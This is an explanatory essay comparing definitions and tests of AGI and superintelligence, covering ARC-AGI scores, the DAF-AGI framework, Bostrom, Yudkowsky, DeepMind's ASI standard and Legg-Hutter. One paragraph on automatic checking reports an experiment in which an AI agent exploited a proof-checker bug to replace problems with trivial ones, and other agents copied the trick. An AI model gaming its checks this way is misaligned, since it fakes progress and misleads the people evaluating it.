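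The procedure is more demanding than that of Hendrycks and colleagues. Testers would write tasks for each faculty and keep them private, and an independent body would audit both the tasks and the results. A large, representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education would then do the same tasks as the system, with the same instructions and tools. For each faculty, the testers would report what percentage of these people the system outperformed.

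The result is a profile with no total, so a high score on one faculty cannot hide a low score on another. A system below the median person on any faculty would probably struggle with some ordinary work, while one above the median on all ten would match at least half the sample on each. Burnell and colleagues would want further scrutiny before drawing conclusions even about a system at the 99th percentile on every faculty, since no sample captures everything people can do.

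So far this is mostly a plan. The paper profiles hypothetical systems and reports large gaps in the available tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. These gaps are a problem because current models may be weakest in those areas. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, tends to guess when it does not know an answer. This looks like a failure of metacognition, though Hendrycks and colleagues would count it under memory retrieval.

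It also matters which people a machine is compared with. DeepMind's founders set such different standards that they could agree on everything a model can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI. Legg, who is one of the framework's authors, uses "minimal AGI" for a machine that can do the kinds of thinking people can typically do. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive, wants a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) describes a test he has proposed, in which a model trained only on what was known in 1911 has to derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Failing it would show little about human-level ability, since almost every physicist alive in 1911 failed to derive the theory too.

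### Speed of learning

François Chollet, who devised the ARC-AGI tests, thinks most of these definitions measure the wrong thing, because a system can score well on familiar tasks if its developers trained it on millions of similar ones. In 2019 he proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires skills its developers did not prepare it for. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, accordingly defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

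The tests consist of puzzles that ordinary people can solve without training. In ARC-AGI-2, the solver works out a rule from a few example pictures and applies it to a new one. ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, is a set of 135 small games with no instructions, so the player has to discover the controls, rules and goal.

The best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24% of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) concluded that the reasoning of frontier models was still limited by what their training data covered. Models then improved very quickly and had more or less mastered the two earlier tests by the time ARC-AGI-3 appeared, but according to The Decoder every frontier model scored below 1% on the new one.

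ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* explains why GPT-5.5 scored only 0.43% and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 only 0.18%. In 160 recorded games, the models often identified what a button did but not what it was for. They treated new games as old ones such as Tetris or Breakout, and wasted moves on rules that did not apply. In one game, Opus cleared the first level in 37 moves under the false assumption that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing objects into matching shapes, and Opus never recovered from the mistake.

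GPT-5.6, released in July, shows how much a judgement about artificial general intelligence can depend on the test. It scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, although the same organisation designed both tests to measure the same idea of intelligence. A newspaper could have reported that the model was close to human or nowhere near, depending on which score it used.

OpenAI blamed part of the low score on the way ARC Prize ran the test. The standard software did not let the model keep its earlier reasoning or compress a long history of moves, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). ARC Prize may now report two results, one from the standard setup, where every model gets the same minimal software and keeps only the notes it writes, and one from a setup where the model can use the memory features its developer designed.

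These scores show a very large difference. For OpenAI's models, the ARC-AGI-2 figure is the one ARC Prize lists for the whole model family.

| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | ARC-AGI-3, developer's features |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | 92.5% | 7.8% | Not listed |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 91.3% | 49.8% | 97.5% |
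| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 93.8% | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

The ARC-AGI-2 scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*, and the latest standard scores come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. Small teams have also caught up quickly. The winner's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), reports that the best competition entry scored 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2 with open-source AI and no internet access.

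When GPT-6 Astra came out, many reports compared its 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The two figures came from different setups, as TNW points out in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, where it admits making the same mistake. In the standard setup, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months, which was still a large improvement.

Which setup to use depends on the purpose of the test. A buyer who wants to know what a product can do should look at the score with the developer's features, because customers will use those features too. Burnell and colleagues also favour testing the whole system, though they admit the awkward consequence that a person would become more intelligent by picking up a calculator. The standard setup is fairer for comparing one company's model with another's.

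With OpenAI's memory features, Astra also learned efficiently. It needed fewer moves than the median successful human player on 96% of the levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize still does not call Astra AGI. It had warned at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of life. It also expects a future AGI to solve the games in the standard setup, where the best score so far is 81.2%. Its next test, due in early 2027, will focus on inventing new ideas.

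Critics suspect that this approach measures only skill at one kind of puzzle. The quick succession of tests gives them some support, since models that had mastered one version made little progress on the next. But the tests can be replaced without changing the definition. As with the "Levels of AGI" grid, a poor result is much stronger evidence against AGI than a perfect result is for it.

### Dropping the term

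In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun and three co-authors argue for abandoning the concept of AGI. They think "general" is the wrong word for a machine that matches humans, because humans are specialists who are good at what evolution required of them and poor at much else. Even Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player in history, is bad at chess compared with an ordinary computer program.

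Hassabis and Elon Musk replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They argued that a human brain can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. LeCun and his co-authors answer that real brains have limited time and memory, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. That is true, but it matters little to someone choosing office software, because most buyers take "general" to mean that one system can handle many unrelated kinds of human work, as people plainly can.

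Their replacement, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, is an intelligence that can learn to exceed humans at anything important they do, and can also do useful things that humans cannot. They would measure it by how fast it adapts to new tasks, which avoids having to test a machine on everything at once. But the definition doesn't specify who decides what is "important", and "economically valuable" in OpenAI's charter has much the same problem. The definition also sets a higher standard than most definitions of AGI, so adopting it would change a company's goal as well as the term it uses.

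Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers the term "powerful AI". In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he called the term AGI imprecise and said it carried too much baggage from science fiction. He described a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. This standard is clear but far above the typical person in Legg's definition, so a reader who treats "powerful AI" as Anthropic's name for AGI will misunderstand any forecast that uses it.

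### Has AGI already arrived?

In 2026 the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues argued in *Nature* that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived. LeCun and his co-authors disagree, partly because they do not think language alone is enough for intelligence. They mention Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's test, in which a machine has to make coffee in a kitchen it has never seen. This objection works only if AGI includes physical skill. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately leave such skill out, and so does the "Levels of AGI" grid, so a machine that fails the coffee test might still qualify under those definitions.

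J. E. Aguilera Briones has proposed a more systematic way to examine such claims. The framework, called DAF-AGI, appears in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*. It rates each definition as high, partial or low on five points:

- whether competent people could agree on the result of a test;
- whether the definition requires ability across many different fields;
- whether it is explicit about the system's autonomy, meaning whether an AGI must set its own goals or may simply respond to prompts;
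- whether it specifies the comparison group or other standard;
- whether results from different years remain comparable.

Aguilera Briones then applied each definition to the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. This claim combines arguments common between 2023 and 2025 and does not summarize Chen's article. The verdicts rest on evidence from 2024 and 2025.

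| What the definition measures | Testable | Broad | Clear on autonomy | Clear comparison | Stable | Verdict on the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance on chosen tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low | AGI, if one accepts the tasks |
| Paid work (OpenAI's charter) | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Undecided without evidence about jobs |
| Position on the "Levels of AGI" grid | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial | Only "Emerging" |
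| Test battery (Hendrycks and colleagues) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | Not AGI |
| Speed of learning (Chollet) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | Not AGI |
| Nothing, because it rejects a threshold | Low | – | – | – | – | None |

The claim holds only under the loosest definition. This is easy to miss because the claim uses the phrase "well-educated adult" from Hendrycks and colleagues but omits their requirement that the machine match this adult in all ten abilities. Similarly, drafting wills better than the average solicitor does not show that a trainee could do the rest of a solicitor's job.

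Supporters of the claim can reasonably reply that if a system already does most of what an educated adult is paid to do, requiring human-like memory or skill at odd puzzles may set the standard too high. Aguilera Briones accepts this argument as legitimate, but it is an argument for choosing one definition over another. Supporters should make it openly and state their definition when they claim that AGI has arrived.

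The verdicts also need updating, most of all on speed of learning, where DAF-AGI relied on the 24% from 2025. That gap has since closed. Someone who denies that today's models are AGI on Chollet's definition now has to point to the standard ARC-AGI-3 scores, or to kinds of learning that the games do not cover. On paid work, Epoch's trial is evidence that AGI has not arrived. The test battery has no published scores for 2026 models, so it cannot be used to test claims about them. OpenAI claimed in September that "we've entered the AGI era", which Live Science reported with the release of GPT-6 Astra. That claim is therefore better supported than similar claims in 2025, but it still depends on the definition.

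The DAF-AGI ratings are best treated as one informed opinion. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions, wrote the criteria and did all the rating, and nobody has checked whether a second person would give the same ratings. The performance definition was also always likely to do badly, because it is a reconstruction that names no tasks or comparison group. The five points are more useful than the ratings, because a reader can apply them to a new definition in a few minutes.

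### Who decides what counts as AGI

The other half of DAF-AGI is an unscored audit. It records who wrote a definition, what they stand to gain from a verdict, who can declare that a system has met it, whether outsiders can verify or appeal that decision, and who can change the definition later. A company with a stake in the verdict can write a good definition, but its customers would still want someone else to judge whether its system meets it.

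OpenAI's charter looks weak on this audit because the company wrote the definition and can revise it, and no outside body verifies the result. OpenAI could also gain from either verdict, since announcing AGI may attract investors and denying it may keep regulators away. Similar questions arose in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, and the two companies twice changed the arrangements that depended on AGI.

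The academic definitions are more independent, though none is fully so. Hendrycks's co-authors work at many institutions and took their ten abilities from an existing theory, but they adapted the tests and did the scoring themselves. ARC Prize is a nonprofit that publishes its methods and gives each version of its tests a number, but it also designs the puzzles and decides when to replace them. DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" includes the company's own models in its grid.

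Aguilera Briones is most concerned about the countries and organisations that have to use definitions written elsewhere. The paper cites an index of nineteen Latin American countries that together produce about 6.6% of the world's output but receive about 1.12% of global AI investment. A government in that position is unlikely to write the tests that everyone uses. If it adopts a foreign measure of "AI maturity", it may spend public money improving its score without first deciding whether the score measures what its citizens need.

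The proposed remedy is for a government to have people who can understand an imported definition of AGI, challenge it, check how it applies locally and reject a later revision. Aguilera Briones calls this capacity "definitional sovereignty" and discloses that wider interest in the idea would benefit the author's own research. A government need not invent its own definition, and common definitions make it easier to compare systems across borders. The same advice suits a company, which can accept a supplier's definition of AGI and still insist on running the test itself.

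### Matching the definition to the decision

A definition that suits one purpose can be a poor choice for another. DAF-AGI rates definitions by how well they would settle a public dispute, which calls for a fixed test and an agreed judge. Aguilera Briones names three other purposes that would change the ratings. People who only want a shared vocabulary can tolerate some vagueness. Forecasters need something they can measure every year, even if it would make a poor legal standard. A safety team needs an early warning, so it may prefer a low threshold that sometimes causes false alarms to a strict one that is met too late.

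A definition based on paid work is the natural starting point for staffing decisions, provided that the employer names the jobs, the expected quality and the amount of supervision. Someone choosing between models for varied office work will learn more from a profile like DeepMind's, even if only a rough one is practical. If the work changes every week, speed of learning matters most. The employer can test it by giving each system a newly invented rule, like the accountant's filing rule, and noting how much help it needs.

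Claims that AGI has arrived should also be tested against the decision they are used to support. Suppose an adviser tells a board that "AGI is here, so we should freeze hiring". The hiring decision depends on whether machines can do the company's jobs at an acceptable cost, and a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would not show that. Epoch's trial is more relevant, but the board would learn more by giving a model a month of the work that a new hire would have done.

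## Deciding what would count as superintelligence

Definitions of AGI differ mainly in what they measure. Definitions of superintelligence require a machine to be far better than humans at nearly everything, but they differ in which humans they compare it with. Good and Bostrom compare it with the best individuals. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher best known for warning that superintelligence could destroy humanity, also compares it with groups. Genewein and colleagues set the highest standard, roughly an entire research field working for ten years.

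| Definition | Who or what? | How many kinds of task? | Compared with whom? | Shown by what? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultraintelligent machine (1965) | A machine | All intellectual activities | Any one person, however clever | No test given, but it could design better machines than people can |
| Superintelligence (1998) | Any single intellect | Practically every field, including wisdom and social skills | The best human brains | No test given |
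| Yudkowsky's scale | Any agent | Every cognitive domain | Every person and every group | Nobody can reliably correct its estimates or improve its plans |
| DeepMind's ASI (2026) | An AI system, possibly millions of copies | Virtually all tasks of human interest | Tens of thousands of coordinated experts | Better results than theirs in about a tenth of the time |

### Beating the best individuals

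Good's ultraintelligent machine can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". It has to beat Magnus Carlsen at chess and the best living physicist at physics, but it doesn't have to beat teams of people. A machine could still be ultraintelligent if it outdid every physicist individually but did worse than three thousand of them designing a particle detector together.

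Taken literally, the word "all" in Good's definition rules out every possible machine. No machine can far surpass a competent adult at noughts and crosses, for example, because the game ends in a draw if both players are careful. Bostrom's 1998 definition avoids this problem by requiring an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". His examples were scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills, so a machine that was brilliant at science but had poor social skills would not qualify.

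The better-known version comes from Bostrom's 2014 book. As *AI as IA* (2025) quotes it, a superintelligence "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Bostrom called this definition tentative, and it is vaguer than the 1998 version about which humans are meant, because it replaces "the best human brains" with "humans". If that means most humans, a good tax lawyer already meets the standard in tax law. Most readers presumably still think of the best humans, but the 1998 wording is better for anyone who needs a definite comparison group.

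*AI as IA* also notes that Bostrom allows for "domain-specific" superintelligences, which are far better than people in one field and useless outside it. Stockfish and AlphaFold fit that description, though they are too narrow to be ASIs. A supplier could cite Bostrom when calling a fraud detector a domain-specific superintelligence. That claim may be true, but it would certainly be false if the supplier's brochure later dropped "domain-specific".

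"Ultraintelligence" has also acquired a second meaning. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane place it one level above superintelligence and require the machine to be able to improve its own architecture. Good treated self-improvement as a consequence of his definition, not a condition, and his "ultraintelligence" describes nearly the same machine as Bostrom's "superintelligence". When a recent paper uses "ultraintelligence", it helps to check which sense it means.

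### Faster minds and better minds

A machine could be "much smarter" than a person in more than one way. Bostrom's book distinguishes speed, quality and collective superintelligence, the last of which is made up of many smaller intellects. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of the book's chapter on these forms, describes speed superintelligence as a mind that does what a human could do, but faster.

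In 1998 Bostrom used the name "weak superintelligence" for a mind that is as able as a human's but runs faster. If processors doubled in speed every eighteen months, as he assumed, a machine exactly as able as a person would think eight times as fast after four and a half years, even if nobody improved its software. At a thousand times human speed, it could do almost three years of human thinking in a day.

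Quality superintelligence is the ability to do intellectual work that people cannot do in practice, however long they take. Pablo and Leo, in *Quality superintelligence*, an entry in the EA Forum's wiki, add that a system with this ability must be at least as fast as a typical human mind. Bostrom compares its advantage over humans to the advantage humans have over other animals, which could not understand a lease even if they had a thousand years.

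The computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019) doubted that speed belongs in the definition. He argued that engineers can always add speed by running more processors in parallel, so it is hard to connect speed itself with any advance in a program's intelligence. Bostrom would answer that either form could eventually produce the other. A fast mind could use its extra time to design a better one, so the two have the same "indirect reach" even though their "direct reach" differs.

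That answer assumes the fast mind is clever enough to design a better one. An average office worker with a thousand extra years might learn a lot of law and medicine but never work out how to build a greater intellect. Wilks's objection is therefore a good reason to report speed separately. "It does a week of our analysts' work in an hour" is a useful and testable claim, but it could be true even if the machine can't do anything beyond the analysts' abilities.

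### Yudkowsky's scale

Yudkowsky grades performance one domain at a time, on a scale with five levels:

- subhuman, or worse than most people;
- par-human, or about as good as most people, with some strengths and weaknesses;
- weakly superhuman, or better than most people all of the time and better than everyone most of the time;
- strongly superhuman, or better than everyone by a significant margin;
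- optimal, meaning that no better performance is possible.

A superintelligence has to be strongly superhuman or optimal in every cognitive domain. The definition includes "optimal" to cover tasks like noughts and crosses, where the best a machine can do is never lose. This lets the definition keep Good's word "all" without becoming impossible to satisfy.

The scale includes a test that does not depend on rankings. If a machine is superintelligent, no person or group should be able to say in advance which way its estimates will be wrong. For example, its estimate of the number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun may well be wrong, but a physicist should not be able to predict that it will be 10% too low because the machine failed to account for how light hydrogen is. If the physicist can find that error, the machine should have found and corrected it too. The test also applies to plans. If a person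 can point to a course of action that would clearly serve the machine's goals better than the one it has chosen, the machine is probably not superintelligent.

This makes the standard very demanding, but it also makes a claim unusually easy to refute. A critic can do so with one reliable correction, without being cleverer than the machine overall.

### Google DeepMind's ten-year standard

Genewein and colleagues wanted to avoid arguing about where an individual ends and a group begins, so they set a standard above both. An ASI must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology and knowledge available in 2010. It must do so on virtually every kind of task people care about, and finish perhaps ten times faster or more.

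The machine would have about one year to produce a better result than ten thousand experts would in ten years, which is 100,000 person-years of work. "Tens of thousands" strictly means at least twenty thousand experts, or 200,000 person-years. The machine need not do the same amount of work, because a good idea might save most of it. The experts and their excellent coordination are hypothetical. If a smaller team or a lone genius would do better than the crowd, the machine has to beat them instead.

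The technology date is fixed because tools make people more capable. If the experts could always use the latest tools, the standard would rise with every new model. Eventually they could build an ASI, give it the problem and hand in its answer, so no machine could ever exceed them. Experts who started in 2010 could not have built an ASI within ten years.

No one can assemble the comparison group, since people cannot forget what they have learned since 2010. A model trained on later research also starts with discoveries that the experts would have to make for themselves, so some of its lead would come from other people's work. This advantage could be large for a problem that depends on recent biology.

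The report considers a stricter definition, "human obsolescence", under which a system is an ASI if it performs virtually the same alone as it does with a large group of people helping it. A machine that designed excellent bridges but still benefited from engineers' corrections would not qualify. This standard could be much higher than the first, because people may be able to contribute something even to a machine far more capable than they are. Genewein and colleagues set it aside partly for that reason, and partly because the name encourages the mistaken belief that people would no longer be needed. Even if people could add nothing to the machine's reasoning, someone would still have to decide what was worth asking for.

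They also mention a system that performs as well as a human expert, but no better, at a broad range of tasks. They think this would arguably be a form of superintelligence too, because no person has ever been an expert in everything. The system falls between their AGI and their ASI, and they do not name it. A name would be useful, because this may well be the next system that companies want to advertise.

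### The Legg–Hutter measure

All of these definitions compare machines with people. Legg and Hutter tried to avoid that comparison in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), which defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment can be any game, job or problem in which the agent acts, sees what happens and receives a reward.

One of their examples is a game in which the player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads. A correct guess wins both coins. With fair coins the best strategy is always to guess one, but an intelligent player who notices that the coins are biased will switch. Legg and Hutter limit the total reward in each environment to 1, so that no single game can dominate the result, and then add up the agent's scores:

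intelligence = sum over all environments of 2^(−K) × the agent's score

K is the length, in binary digits, of the shortest computer program that describes the environment. Each extra digit halves the environment's weight, so an environment that follows a simple rule counts for much more than one that needs a long program.

In a toy case with two environments, the first has K = 1, so its weight is 1/2, and the second has K = 3, so its weight is 1/8.

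| Agent | Score in the simple environment (weight 1/2) | Score in the complex environment (weight 1/8) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.6 | 1 | 0.425 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.125 |

Agent A specialises in the simple environment and fails completely in the complex one, yet it scores higher than B, which copes with both. With equal weights, B would average 0.8 and A 0.5. Agent C specialises in the complex environment and scores very low. Legg and Hutter make a similar point about Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion. Chess takes a long program to describe and Deep Blue could do nothing else, so it would score lower than a crude learning program that picks up simple patterns across environments.

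Some weighting is unavoidable, because infinitely many environments can't all be weighted equally. Legg and Hutter chose this one because of Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence is usually the best. Under this weighting, agents that favor simple explanations score higher. An intelligent person asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10. A complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next, but 58 would be wrong on an IQ test.

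*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. This objection makes some sense for a hospital, which wants a system that does well with its own patients. It has no reason to care more about some other problem just because a computer scientist could describe that problem in fewer digits.

The ranking can also depend on the choice of programming language. In a different language, the second environment could have the shorter description, with K values of 3 for the first environment and 1 for the second. The totals would then be 0.125 for A and 0.575 for B, which reverses the result. Legg and Hutter point out that switching languages can change K only by a limited amount, which becomes unimportant for very long descriptions. For short ones it can decide the ranking, and Genewein and colleagues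 concede that the choice of language may matter in practice.

Nobody can calculate the real total, because no general method finds the shortest program for every environment. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes the measure as only "asymptotically computable", meaning that a computer can get closer and closer to the answer but has no practical way of finishing.

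Genewein and colleagues still use the Legg–Hutter measure, though not literally. They infer a continuum of intelligence from it, and it also gives them a theoretical maximum, AIXI. This is an ideal agent, devised by Hutter, that considers every computable explanation of what it sees and plans accordingly. No agent can score higher than AIXI, but no computer can run it. An ASI would lie somewhere between people and AIXI.

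### Testing for superintelligence

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) proposes a pass mark for superintelligence. Testers would sort tasks into families and compare the system with a group of experts on each, under the same conditions. The system's margin in a family is its average lead over the experts divided by the standard error, a measure of how much that average could vary by chance. A margin of 2 or more would count as a win. To qualify as a superintelligence, the system would have to win in every family, keep improving itself at an increasing rate, and score near the maximum for coordination and physical skill.

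This is much clearer than "greatly exceeds", but it tests whether a lead is real, not how large it is. Suppose a system leads the experts by an average of one point out of a hundred, and the lead on individual tasks typically varies by ten points. With 100 tasks the margin is 1, so the system fails. With 400 tasks the same lead gives a margin of 2, so it passes. A buyer should also ask for the lead in plain units, such as errors avoided or days saved.

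Repeating DeepMind's comparison even once would also take thousands of experts ten years, and Genewein and colleagues admit that such a benchmark would be completely impractical. They also doubt that people would recognise an ASI from mundane tasks alone. For example, it would write a polite letter to a late payer about as well as an existing chatbot does.

Testers could make systems compete with one another, as they already do with chess engines, or give them open problems, such as unanswered scientific questions. Competition shows which machine is better but not how far either is ahead of people. Open problems are a more convincing test, but results come slowly and only some answers are easy to check.

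Automatic checking can also go wrong. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent discovered a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one. The trick spread quickly, although other agents denounced it, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. Judged only by the number of problems solved, the group would have seemed to become much more capable all of a sudden.

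### How long the gap after AGI might last

The gap in ability between AGI and ASI is huge under DeepMind's definitions, from that of a median person to that of an entire research field. Many people nevertheless expect ASI to arrive soon after AGI.

One reason is that software is easy to copy. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the useful computing available to AI developers grows about tenfold a year, because chips improve by a factor of 1.5, spending grows by a factor of 2.5 and programs become three times as efficient. If that continued, a company that could afford to run one human-level system could run 100,000 of them five years later. That many expert-level copies would do 100,000 person-years of work in a year, the figure in DeepMind's standard.

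The copies would still have to do better than the human experts, and nobody knows whether they would. Human teams benefit from members who know different things and make different mistakes, while copies of one model may all have the same blind spot. The first AGI might also be worse than experts at many tasks.

A second reason is Good's argument that machines could design better machines. Bostrom added in 1998 that funding would increase as the rewards became obvious, and that engineers could copy a skill from one machine to another, whereas every human surgeon has to train from the beginning. In his 2014 book he expressed the argument as a fraction:

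speed of improvement = effort devoted to improvement / difficulty of improving further

Bostrom calls the effort "optimization power" and the difficulty "recalcitrance". He expected the effort to grow as machines joined in and thought the difficulty would probably fall, which would make the transition fast or moderately fast. The speed of progress is defined as effort divided by difficulty, so his conclusion depends on those two expectations. If machines double the effort while the next advance becomes twice as difficult, progress continues at the same speed. *Superintelligence 6*, another post from the reading group, calls his argument one of the most controversial in the book and disputes it.

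Some evidence about difficulty comes from the chip industry. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that keeping up the historical rate of progress in chips now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Training that many people takes decades. If computing grew tenfold a year, a company could run 18 times as many artificial researchers after a little more than a year. Some of that growth comes from higher spending, though. On a constant budget, growth would be 4.5-fold a year, and the same increase would take just under two years. Either way, artificial researchers could offset a rise in difficulty within two years that took humans half a century to offset.

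Adding researchers does not speed up every part of research. Cells take time to grow, chip factories take years to build, and a clinical trial has to run until it is clear whether the patients recover. AI research depends on large experiments, so even a laboratory staffed entirely by machines would spend much of its time waiting for results.

A deeper doubt is whether systems that learn mainly from human writing can get beyond human ideas. Genewein and colleagues call this the abstraction barrier. They think it highly improbable that a modern model would arrive at general relativity if it were trained on just as much text, but with only the science known before Newton. The psychologist and philosopher Margaret Boden distinguished finding something new within an existing way of thinking from creating a new one. Genewein and colleagues place AI's achievements so far mostly in the first category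 and suggest that the second may be the hallmark of ASI. The barrier is a serious possibility but a weak basis for planning, because a system could transform most industries without inventing a new kind of physics.

*Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that the assumptions behind superintelligence and the singularity have not been investigated in detail. That criticism was fair for a long time, but the DeepMind report now cites several quantitative models of how quickly AI research might accelerate. In a 2008 postscript to his 1998 paper, Bostrom put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at less than 50%, which is less confident than his reputation suggests. Planners with a forecast for AGI should therefore neither use the same date for ASI nor assume that ASI will come decades later.

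### Objections to the concept

Some critics think superintelligence makes no sense because intelligence is not a single quantity. *AI as IA* remarks that accounts of superintelligence typically treat it as "more of the same", as if intelligence were one thing that could keep increasing. The uneven abilities of current models support this complaint. A system can improve in mathematics without improving in judgement, and there is no natural way to weigh one against the other.

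The definitions by Bostrom and Yudkowsky compare the machine with people separately in each field, so a machine far ahead of everyone in every field qualifies however the fields are weighted. In the toy case, the order of A and B depends on the weights, but an agent that scored 1 in both environments would never rank below either of them, whatever the weights. The objection still applies to the phrase "virtually all". A machine that leads in 95 fields out of 100 might be a superintelligence if the other five are minor ones such as crossword puzzles, but not if they include planning and learning from mistakes.

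*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* gives a mathematical version of the objection. According to the "No Free Lunch" theorem, no single learning method works best for every problem, so a general intelligence is impossible. This is a sound argument against a machine that is best at everything, but a superintelligence only has to beat humans, who are subject to the theorem as well. The theorem also gives no special weight to the kinds of problem people face, and the real world contains many regularities that a good learner can exploit.

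Another objection is that the human standard keeps changing. A doctor with a modern scanner and a search engine can do things that no doctor could do in 1965, so a machine that would have amazed Good might seem ordinary now. DeepMind avoids this problem by fixing a date, but nobody can carry out the comparison that this requires. For everyday purposes, it is enough for anyone who claims that a system is superhuman to state the year and the tools, as in "better than our radiologists in 2026 using their usual software".

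The definitions of superintelligence require only a lead over humans. They don't require magic, although some enthusiasts write about it that way and people object to the idea for that reason. An ASI could not send a signal faster than light or predict the weather indefinitely. It also could not play provably perfect chess, because that would mean searching an impossibly large number of positions. It would often lack information, and it would still have to wait ten years for the results of a ten-year experiment.

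These limits are only partly reassuring. Existing chess engines beat everyone without playing perfectly, because good approximations need far less computing than perfect solutions. Yudkowsky makes the same point about physical limits in general with the example of a supernova, whose heat is finite but still deadly. Genewein and colleagues conclude that we can infer very little from the known limits about whether an ASI could, for example, cure ageing. Anyone who claims that it will, or that it never could, is guessing.

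### Where the systems of late 2026 stand

No existing system is a superintelligence by any of the definitions in the table, although some systems have met parts of them.

AI sometimes achieves extraordinary results on individual tasks. Mathematicians had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years before Alpöge and Claude did it in six weeks. On that one problem, a person working with a model did better than a whole research field had done in far more than ten years. Genewein and colleagues also mention a run in which AI rewrote a 500,000-line program in a different programming language in under two weeks, and another in which it found almost a thousand security flaws in Linux, a widely used operating system, and drafted repairs.

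Each of these results concerns one kind of work, mostly in mathematics or software, where a computer can check the answer. Bostrom's phrase "domain-specific superintelligence" may soon fit some systems in those fields, as it already fits Stockfish at chess. Current models can read several books in seconds, which gives them part of the speed a speed superintelligence needs. But a speed superintelligence must also be able to do everything a typical human mind can do, which these models cannot.

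Current models fail to meet Good's and Bostrom's definitions for the same reason. In Epoch AI's trial, even the strongest models did not meet the standard for an ordinary employee, let alone far surpass the best people at everything. Genewein and colleagues list continual learning, very long tasks and reliable planning as weaknesses of current models, and these abilities matter in almost every occupation.

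Yudkowsky's test is even easier to apply. GPT-6.2 Astra guesses so often that a user who wants accuracy can improve its behaviour by telling it to admit ignorance more often, which a superintelligence would not need to be told.

DeepMind's standard is even harder to meet, because it requires results like the Riemann proof in virtually every field, from a system working without a mathematician to guide it. A company that claims to have reached superintelligence will present its most impressive achievements, so a customer learns more by asking for the system's worst results on ordinary tasks and which fields human experts still outperform it in.

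## Telling collective intelligence from superintelligence

By DeepMind's standard, an ASI must outperform large groups, which can do things no individual can. No engineer could design and build an airliner alone, but a manufacturer can. The manufacturer is collectively intelligent, yet few people would call it a superintelligence. The distinction is harder to keep when a supplier sells software that links people together, or a team of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision), and calls it superintelligence.

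### What collective intelligence means

Lévy described collective intelligence as a "universally distributed intelligence" that people constantly improve and coordinate in real time, so that it puts their skills to good use. He added that its basis must be the "mutual recognition and enrichment of individuals", not the worship of a community, a condition that MIT OpenCourseWare's *Collective Intelligence Versus the Expert Paradigm* also quotes. His description is partly an ideal, so a company that made clever products while ignoring most of what its staff knew would fall short of it.

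Malone's definition contains no such ideal. His examples are families, companies, countries and armies, all of which act intelligently at least some of the time. He thinks "collective stupidity" is just as possible. "Collective intelligence" in his sense therefore doesn't indicate how well a group performs.

Malone and his colleagues collected more than 200 cases and found about 19 recurring patterns of organisation. The Linux operating system combines two of them and shows that a collectively intelligent group can have a boss. Anyone may contribute a piece of the program, which is the "crowd" pattern, but its founder Linus Torvalds and a few lieutenants decide which pieces go in, which is the "hierarchy" pattern.

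The MIT Center for Collective Intelligence, which Malone founded, uses the word "supermind" for new combinations of people and computers. A supermind need not be a superintelligence, because a group only has to seem intelligent to count as one, and even a well-run club can qualify. The center's research question is how to connect people and computers so that together they act more intelligently than any person, group or computer ever has, which is a far higher standard. A full answer might well produce a superintelligence, but the center presents this as a question to investigate, not as something it has built.

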